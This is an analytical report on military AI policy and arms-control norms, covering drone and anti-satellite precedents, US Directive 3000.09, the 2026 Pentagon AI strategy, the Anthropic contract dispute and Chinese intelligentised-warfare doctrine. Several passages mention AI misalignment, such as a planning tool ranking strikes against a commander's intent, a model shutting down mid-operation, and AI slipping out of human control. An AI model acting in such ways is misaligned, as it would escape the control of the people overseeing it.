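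American export terms also failed to bring other sellers into line. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, 35 countries restrict sales of missiles and drones. They were to refuse nearly all sales of those that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which included the larger American armed drones. The United States refused armed drones to Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, and both bought them from China, which is not a member. To compete with other sellers, the United States announced in July 2020 that it would stop applying this near-ban to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour.

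The use of armed drones also spread. Britain killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria in August 2015 and told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. By early 2016 Pakistan, Iraq and Nigeria had all carried out drone strikes inside their own borders. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian armour in 2020. In Ethiopia, whose government had bought drones from several countries, a drone strike on a camp for displaced people in January 2022 killed more than fifty.

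Most of the spread of armed drones did not depend on American precedent. A government fighting rebels at home or an army on its border can rely on the ordinary laws of war, and drones are useful enough to attract buyers anyway. American influence is easier to see in cross-border strikes on armed groups, where other governments have repeated American legal arguments. The limits the United States later set on its own strikes had much less influence, coming twelve years after the first strike, when other states had long watched it fight without them.

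### Destructive anti-satellite tests

The United States, Russia, China and India have all shown that they can destroy a satellite with a missile launched from Earth, known as a direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon. According to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, anti-satellite tests by these four states have created 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. After a Russian test in November 2021 produced more than 1,500 trackable pieces, the seven people aboard the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules.

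In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive anti-satellite tests. Canada made the same pledge in May. New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland and Australia followed, and France was the ninth to join, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022).

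The United States then took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which on 7 December 2022 adopted a resolution calling on all states to make the pledge. The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) records 155 votes in favour, 9 against and 9 abstentions, with 20 members not voting. Of the other three states that had destroyed a satellite, Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. The remaining votes against came from Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria.

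Far fewer states have made the pledge than voted for the norm. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, counted 37 by October 2023, after the European Union's members had joined as a bloc. Three years later the number was still about three dozen, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. Of the General Assembly's 193 members, 80 per cent voted for the norm and 19 per cent have made the pledge. The norm has therefore passed the one-third tipping point if votes count, but is well short of it if only pledges do. Neither figure shows much about the critical states. Three of the four members that have destroyed a satellite have not made the pledge, and it requires nothing difficult of the other 189.

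Sooi studied why so many states voted for a pledge they did not then make. Developing countries worried about debris and their own access to space, and some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, did much to win broad support. But many of these governments lacked the technical and legal expertise to judge what a pledge would commit them to. Sooi's evidence on motives is limited because it includes only eight interviews, none with a state that abstained, and a written reply from Nigeria.

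Opponents called the resolution too narrow and wanted a legally binding treaty first. They had a point that the pledge would restrict some states more than others. The United States can give up destructive tests and keep the capability, because its missile-defence interceptors can also hit satellites, which follow predictable paths and are easier targets than missiles. It used one to destroy a satellite of its own in 2008. But Russia and China also have interceptors that could hit satellites, so they too would give up little by making the pledge.

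Russia and China care more about what the US pledge leaves out. They want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, and they point to Golden Dome, an American missile-defence plan that includes space-based interceptors. The United States replies that bans on technologies are unworkable and offers rules of behaviour instead. The Lowy Institute's article concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the United States also made agreement harder by citing Chinese and Russian tests in its pledge but not its own.

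On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said the country "now has on-orbit space control weapons". It was the first time the United States had acknowledged deploying weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). A day later General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said the weapons could defend against "space-enabled attacks", which suggests they might also disable satellites that help an enemy fight on the ground. Neither man explained what the weapons do. In Marcia Smith's *Meink* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggested they might be jammers, which create no debris.

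The announcement broke no promise, because the American pledge covers only tests that destroy satellites, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. Samson nevertheless expected China and Russia to use Meink's statement as evidence of American bad faith or as an excuse for their own programmes. China warned of an arms race, and Russia said there was still time to stop one (CNA, *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, 2026).

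On 5 December Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to hide it. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) describes this as a missile defence test. Such a weapon takes years to develop, so China probably did not build it in response to Meink.

The pledge survives, but with less support from the state that started it. Congress never made it law, and in July 2026 American diplomats gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space without mentioning it. No state has carried out a destructive test since Russia's in 2021. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the pledge works, because eleven years also passed between the American interception in 2008 and India's test in 2019, when no state had made such a pledge.

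### When a leader's norm spreads

The anti-satellite norm won much wider support than the drone declaration, partly because states gave up less by following it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that destructive tests have little military value. The debris endangers the tester's own satellites, rivals already know what the missiles can do, and a state can check its weapons through simulations and missile-defence tests. Tight limits on drones would have deprived governments of a useful weapon and a growing market. Norms may therefore spread most easily when they restrain states least.

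Followers could also check whether the United States was keeping its pledge, because ground-based radars can track the debris from a destroyed satellite. Its drone campaign was harder to monitor because much of it was secret, and outsiders could not fully verify the casualty figures even after the United States published them.

Support from beyond the leader's allies also mattered. The first nine countries to follow the United States were all wealthy democracies, and most were its allies. If the effort had stopped there, Russia and China could have dismissed it as a Western project. Developing countries had their own reason to vote for the resolution, because debris threatens everyone's satellites.

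These conditions partly match those Sweijs and Romansky consider favourable to any norm, namely that key states can accept it, others can verify compliance, and someone can enforce it. Nobody can enforce either the drone declaration or the anti-satellite pledge. Two cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

Military AI meets these conditions unevenly. States sacrifice little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because no government openly wants to give up that control, but outsiders can't see whether they keep the promise. Limits on targeting software would be a major sacrifice for any army that relies on it, and just as hard to check. Sweijs and Romansky think verification may be possible despite secrecy, and cite an exercise in which Britain and Norway worked out how to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. Software is harder to verify in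 one respect, because an army can change it after the inspectors leave.

### Bans made without the leaders

The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions do not fit easily with any theory that gives leading states the central role. Six non-governmental organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. When consensus talks under the CCW produced only modest restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW. By May 1997 about 60 states, close to a third of the world's total, supported a ban. Britain and France, which had both produced mines, came to support it that year, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in December. Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and governments adopted that treaty in 2008.

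The United States had helped start the movement against mines. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and President Clinton called for their eventual elimination in 1994. But in the final negotiations it asked for an exception for Korea, the other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. It could not block the treaty because the negotiators had left the forum where it had a veto.

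Defenders of the leader-centred view reply that the states most likely to use anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions stayed out of the treaties banning them. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty. Russia has used both weapons on a large scale in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024.

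The reply is strong, but states outside the mine ban treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines itself since the 1991 Gulf War, and for much of that time its governments restricted them while rejecting the treaty. A campaign can therefore restrain a leading state that never signs. Campaigning against targeting software is harder, because the victim of an air strike can rarely tell whether a machine recommended the target, whereas a mine injury has an obvious cause.

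A ban that the main users of a weapon haven't joined is also vulnerable when one of those users threatens its neighbours. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty because they wanted to be able to mine their frontiers.

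## How United States doctrine for military AI has changed

The orders a leading state gives its own forces are better evidence of what it will accept than the declarations it makes abroad. The main American order on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is mainly meant to stop weapons from attacking the wrong targets. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, added an AI strategy that is mainly meant to get AI into use faster.

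### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, not law, so the department can revise it without Congress. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

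If an operator sees a column of six tanks and launches a missile that picks which one to hit, the missile is semi-autonomous, because the operator chose that column. If the operator instead sends a drone to search a valley and attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because the operator chose a general class of targets and not a specific group. The Ukrainian drones that keep flying at a target after the pilot has picked it would be semi-autonomous.

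Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a human to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where to release a weapon, how long it may operate and what it may attack. This flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, whereas the operator of a drone circling a town may have half an hour. But a standard that varies with circumstances is hard for outsiders to apply. It is also much looser than the American commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

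The firmest part of the directive is the senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins. A similar group, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research, must approve them again before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that it will break off an attack or request instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. A weapon must go through both reviews again if engineers substantially change its algorithms or commanders want to use it against very different targets.

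Weapons that need no senior review include all semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming weapons and other equipment. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon. The department may field a weapon that finds and kills people without anyone approving the individual attack if the weapon passes the review or receives a waiver.

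The directive does not cover much of what armed forces now do with AI. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Targeting software such as Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire weapons, also appears not to require the senior review.

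### Reactions to the 2023 revision

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review, and it set up a working group to help officials through that review. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought this turned a vague process into one that people could follow, without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not radically changed, and for that reason called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

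The revision also incorporated the five ethical principles that the department had adopted in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People should remain answerable for what the AI does, developers should work to reduce unintended bias, staff should understand how a system works, testers should check it for each defined use, and operators should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. These principles apply to the department's AI in general, so unlike the senior review they also cover decision-support systems.

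Outsiders know little about how the directive works in practice. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review since 2012. In January 2023 a defence official declined to say whether any had. Developers may have avoided weapons that needed the review, or the department may have kept its reviews secret. Other governments can copy the procedure, but they cannot learn how strict it is because they do not know which explanation is right.

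On 8 June 2026, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. Trump also ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text. Congress has been working on its own rules, and a Senate panel approved some in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

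### The AI strategy of January 2026

The Trump administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025. On 9 January 2026 the department issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and Hegseth gave a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) says it aims to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wants staff to redesign each procedure and operational concept as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time, not just add AI to existing routines.

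The strategy therefore aims for a lead in doctrine and organisation, which Steckler thought the United States lacked. It begins with seven "Pace-Setting Projects".

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite units with technology developers to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
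| Ender's Foundry | Improve AI-enabled simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Give leading American AI models to three million military and civilian personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents quickly for office work |

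Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to demonstrate something to users. The services, commands and defence agencies each had 30 days to name at least three projects of their own to follow these. The Department of the Air Force has since issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* under the memorandum's authority. In it, Meink, the department's secretary, tells every leader to "dismantle barriers".

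Judging by public figures, GenAI.mil has spread fastest. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai report that more than 1.3 million people, over 40 per cent of the intended users, used it in its first five months, though this count may include people who tried it only once. Agent Network and Project Grant matter more for strategic stability because they concern how the United States would fight and how it would deter. Rivals have to guess what Project Grant means by "dynamic pressure" and who would be subject to it, because the public description does not explain either.

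### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth ordered the department's chief AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. An office that refuses to share data must justify the refusal within seven days. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute.

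In the same memorandum, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, a word AI researchers use for how far a system pursues what people actually want from it. For example, a planning tool would be misaligned if it ranked strikes by how much they destroyed when the commander wanted to keep a war from spreading.

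The department argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that delay also carries risks, because troops with an old model may make mistakes that a newer one would have prevented. Hegseth wrote that frontier models are becoming smarter and more robust every day. He wanted to find problems by giving AI to operators, collecting their feedback within days and sending out corrections faster than an enemy can adapt. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

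This argument is strong for software that summarises reports, where users can spot many errors and correct them easily, but weaker for software that helps choose targets, where an error can kill people before anyone sends feedback. A better score on public tests also does not guarantee that a model will be more reliable at a military task.

The 30-day target also limits testing. If a thorough test takes 90 days and a company releases a new model every 60 days, testers who finish the test will never approve the newest model, and those who meet the target will have done at most a third of the work. More automated tests and early access to models would help, but the memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, alongside contracting and hiring. It does not distinguish between tests that catch dangerous faults and those that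 only duplicate another office's paperwork.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. By then the department had already fallen out with Anthropic over such terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop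 most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

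Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department held that no company should be able to veto lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them.

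Both sides have a reasonable point about who should decide. An elected government is accountable for how it fights in a way that a company isn't, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work. But a company that has tested its model may know better than its customers where the model fails. The department could also have bought another model instead of making the designation, which went much further than ending a contract.

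Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about that designation, which Hegseth made under two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down one designation and the wider bans on federal agencies and contractors. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce its restrictions technically. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only reason for the designation.

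On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly during an important operation, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. He also thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to prevent some authorised uses. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

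Lin's findings are a good answer to the fear that Anthropic would interfere with a model already in military hands, but a weaker one to fears about the next version, which Anthropic would train. The 30-day target makes this problem worse with every supplier, not only Anthropic, because a military that constantly replaces its models has to keep trusting the companies that make them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Congress may also intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026)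 describes a provision in a pending defence bill that would prevent the government from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

### AI in the war with Iran

Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* notes that the United States was already at war with Iran, and its forces were using Claude in that war, when Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March. The department also required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, which shows that a military cannot immediately remove a model it has built into its operations, even when its leaders distrust the maker.

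American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who led the campaign, called this nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. He said that AI tools sorted through data in seconds, doing work that used to take hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

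A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer to consider each one, since planners probably chose many of the targets before the war and several people can review targets at once. If 20 officers shared the work around the clock, each could spend almost half an hour on a target, or about seven minutes if there were only five officers. The public figures do not include the number of reviewers, how long they took or how often they rejected a recommendation, so they cannot show how much human judgement went into the strikes.

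Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran, although AI changed how people exercised it. Critics of decision-support systems worry about that change. A person who checks a machine's list may look only for obvious errors, and may defer to the machine despite contrary evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 does little about this because it appears not to cover these systems. American forces therefore made their most extensive wartime use of AI largely outside the best-known American safeguard for autonomous weapons, though the laws of war and the 2020 principles still applied.

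The department soon made its wartime practice permanent. In March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, which gives the system stable funding. All the combatant commands, which run American operations in each region or field, already used Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

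### Autonomous Warfare Command

The department has also begun to reorganise. In the summer Hegseth put a single manager in charge of unmanned systems and defences against them (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Its planners call their work Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers with cheap longbows defeated a larger French army.

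*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page plan dated 30 November. The planners were to direct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year, and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and to win "the cost exchange" by making an enemy spend more to stop American weapons than the United States spends to make them. The United States lost that exchange in the war with Iran because its interceptors cost far more than Iran's drones.

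Adoption-capacity theory offers one explanation for why a new command might succeed where earlier programmes fell short. An officer whose promotion depends on crewed aircraft has little reason to favour drones that replace them, and separate careers in robotics would create officers who do have a reason. But a new command can become one more office that a programme must satisfy, and the services will still compete with it for money and people.

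The command also needs a law from Congress, as any new combatant command does. The planners wrote that if Congress does not pass one, Hegseth can delegate the powers already available. That might give the command a staff and a budget, but hardly the "service-like authorities" Hegseth wants for it.

### New rules, or the same rules faster

Hegseth's defenders can fairly say that the January memorandum did not change the rules for autonomous weapons. It kept the senior review and the existing definitions, and it authorised no weapon that the directive had prohibited, because the directive prohibits none. The board cannot waive statutes or release anyone from the laws of war. Many of the requirements it might waive are also unlikely to make anyone safer. If one office has certified that a program is secure, a second office adds little by spending six months repeating the work.

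Besides speeding things up, the memorandum's "any lawful use" terms remove limits that private suppliers had set. The remaining limits are the law and the department's own policies, which the department can change. For example, American law does not ban lethal autonomous weapons and the directive permits them after review, so Anthropic's restriction on them was stricter than the government's.

The board's powers could matter even more, because they seem to let it waive the requirements of Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, reserved for the deputy secretary in urgent cases, and officials could argue that only this procedure applies. The memorandum's public text does not settle the question, because it never mentions the directive or human judgement over the use of force. It orders the chief AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance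 with the new strategy.

The two documents also conflict over updates. A developer who puts a substantially different model into an autonomous weapon may need two new senior reviews, which would be hard to complete in 30 days. Officials could resolve this by keeping weapons out of the rapid cycle, which would preserve the directive. If they instead decided that most new models are not substantially different, they would weaken the directive without amending it.

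The evidence so far suggests that the United States has kept its formal rules for weapons while loosening much of what surrounds them. The update that Trump ordered is the best test of this. If it keeps both stages of senior review and applies them to weapons that often receive new AI models, mostly the speed of the process will have changed. If it lets officials routinely skip a stage, the rules themselves will have changed. Congress could add limits in either case. Both armed services committees wanted the department to adopt commercial AI and to set up teams to oversee and assess its models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

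### What other states could copy

The review under Directive 3000.09 is worth having because of its test ranges, independent testers, military lawyers and senior officials willing to reject a weapon that a service wants. Any government can copy the directive's text, including its definitions and two approvals, but these people and facilities would be much harder to reproduce.

Hegseth's permissions are much easier to adopt. A defence ministry could create a board to waive its own rules within a week. "Any lawful use" terms are just as easy to write, but a small state has little power to impose them on a foreign AI company. It could avoid the problem by using open-weight models, whose developers cannot see or stop what an army does with them. Any army that can download such models could also meet the 30-day target, if it is willing to test them only briefly.

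Some of the most useful American practices require little money but considerable reorganisation. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends that the Pentagon study and spread the methods of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop decision-support systems together. A small army could do the same if its officers were willing to let engineers work in their headquarters, but it could not easily match American computing power or the data from two decades of operations that Hegseth counts among the country's main advantages.

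Other states also copy what they think their rivals are doing. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told the reporter Jeff Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI in combat, while the United States does not. Chinese officers can draw the opposite conclusion from a published American strategy that ranks delay as more dangerous than imperfect alignment. The researchers at Fudan already describe a persistent American emphasis on deploying quickly. A military that copied this emphasis without the lawyers and testers who still work in the Pentagon would take a larger risk than the United States does.

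## How China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel set patterns of their own

China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel have all been able to study the American example, but none has simply copied it. Chinese officers have written a great deal about AI in war but have not yet used it in a war of their own. Russia and Ukraine learn mostly from each other as they fight. Israel has used targeting software in a densely populated territory against an enemy with no air force.

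### Intelligentised warfare

In 2020 Xi Jinping summed up the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, in three steps: mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains how each step builds on the last. Mechanisation means acquiring modern weapons in large numbers. Informatisation means connecting those weapons and turning what they sense into data. That produces more data than people can handle, so intelligentisation means using AI to manage it, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

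It is unclear how far China's idea of intelligentised warfare is doctrine. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, identifies the decisive turn as the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, in which China's National Defence University treated intelligentised warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. Yet a year later Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found that the PLA had neither an agreed definition of the term nor a formal plan. Both accounts can be right, because a university's book can teach officers how to think about war without telling any unit what to do. China has published no equivalent of the American directive on autonomous weapons, so outsiders rely largely on officers' essays, research papers and parades.

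In 2025, two officers from an air-defence brigade in China's Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, gave one of the more concrete descriptions of how software would assign targets. Headquarters would issue a live list of targets, and software would compare what each available weapon could do to them, assign the tasks and complete the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. Planners would no longer match each target to a particular aircraft or battery in advance. The officers borrowed their terms from apps that dispatch orders to drivers. They did not explain at what point a person would approve the strike. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) reports that other Chinese theorists expect human officers and AI to share command decisions, each making up for what the other lacks.

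The PLA's theory of how to win wars predates its interest in AI. According to an earlier study by RAND, the American research institute that also published Wang and colleagues' work, the PLA sees modern war as a clash between two operational systems, the networks of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supplies that each side fights with. In "system destruction warfare", a side wins by paralysing the other's system, even if most of the enemy's forces survive. An American carrier group, for example, depends on satellites, radar aircraft, tankers and data links. If China could jam the links and shoot down the tankers, the carrier might still be afloat, but its aircraft would have less information and a shorter range.

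Choosing which few links to attack is a data-sorting problem that AI can help solve. The PLA first set out the concept of multi-domain precision warfare in 2021, according to SpaceNews. Inside Telecom's *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger* quotes the US Army's training and doctrine command, which describes the concept as a way to quickly find key vulnerabilities in the American system and then strike them with forces from several domains at once, such as air, sea, space and cyberspace.

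### What China borrowed, and what it is for

Much of this vocabulary is American. Major General Zeng Haiqing, writing in 2024, promised that intelligent systems would shorten the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat decisions devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. "Kill chain" is also an American term, and the US Army published its own concept of multi-domain operations in 2018. Chinese state media have shown a GJ-11 drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter, much as the US Air Force plans to pair drones with its pilots. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated publications and concluded that the PLA's AI priorities do not differ markedly from those of other countries.

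Chinese planners want a better network, as American planners do, but they also want a way to break the American one and hope to overtake the United States. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that the aim was to open a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries. China's premier, Li Qiang, has called for "modern military theories with Chinese characteristics", which Observer Research Foundation's *Mapping the Recent Trends in China's Military Modernisation* (2025) interprets as a demand for doctrine not wholly compatible with Western approaches.

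Wang and colleagues think the PLA could also turn to advanced AI to make up for weak commanders. The PLA has long complained of the "five incapables", officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or cope with surprises. Compensating for such officers would be a different reason to automate from the one behind Maven, which was to help analysts. Commanders whose judgment the PLA already doubts are also badly placed to overrule an AI system.

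It is uncertain how much of this exists. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI to run warehouses and training, but only conceptual discussion of faster OODA loops and of machines that cooperate in combat. Their review of the journals ended in July 2025, and there have been signs of progress since. They cite a January 2026 state television report that one operator at the National University of Defense Technology could control more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided tasks among themselves.

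Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes university researchers using DeepSeek's models to build intelligence tools for commanders. None of these systems has been tested in war. PLA researchers complain that they lack realistic combat data, especially for air combat and underwater operations.

Some Chinese officers warn of "information cocoons", in which commanders stop looking beyond what the software offers them, and others warn that enemies could feed it false signals. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI slipping out of human control, but Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found both worries in articles that the PLA's newspaper published in 2023. Their sources may explain the difference, since engineers writing about swarm algorithms have less reason to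 discuss escalation than theorists writing for a newspaper.

Chinese officers who discuss an arms race tend to blame the United States. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would find it easier to intervene abroad. After Google loosened its restrictions on military AI in 2025, a PLA social media account warned the United States against opening Pandora's box. Chinese military commentators therefore already use American permissiveness as an argument, though it is impossible to tell whether it changes China's plans or only helps justify them.

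### What China tells other governments

Chinese diplomats sound more cautious than Chinese officers. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) urges all countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It calls for weapons to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time, and warns against using immature technology that could have serious consequences. It also assumes that countries will keep developing advanced weapons, and it objects to "man-made barriers" in science, a phrase that fits American export controls.

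These requests are addressed to the world and do not tell Chinese officers what to do. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that China has not adopted formal principles for its own forces comparable to the American ones of 2020. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also defines unacceptable weapons narrowly. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of it. A drone that hunted tanks on its own but could be switched off would not meet this definition.

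China repeated its support for human control in an arms-control white paper in November 2025. In the version on the Foreign Ministry's website, the government denies that it is or ever will be in an AI arms race. In the same sentence, it says it is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning intelligentisation, in line with global military trends and its own security needs. The section on military AI does not repeat the call to forgo absolute military advantage or the demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, but it cites the 2021 paper, so China has not withdrawn either point.

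Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) argues that China's practice contradicts its language. The contradiction over human control is smaller than it looks, because a commander who writes the target list could claim to be in control even if software does the rest. American policy allows a similar claim. Professor Fu's generational gap is harder to reconcile with China's promise not to seek absolute advantage, although a professor's article is not government policy.

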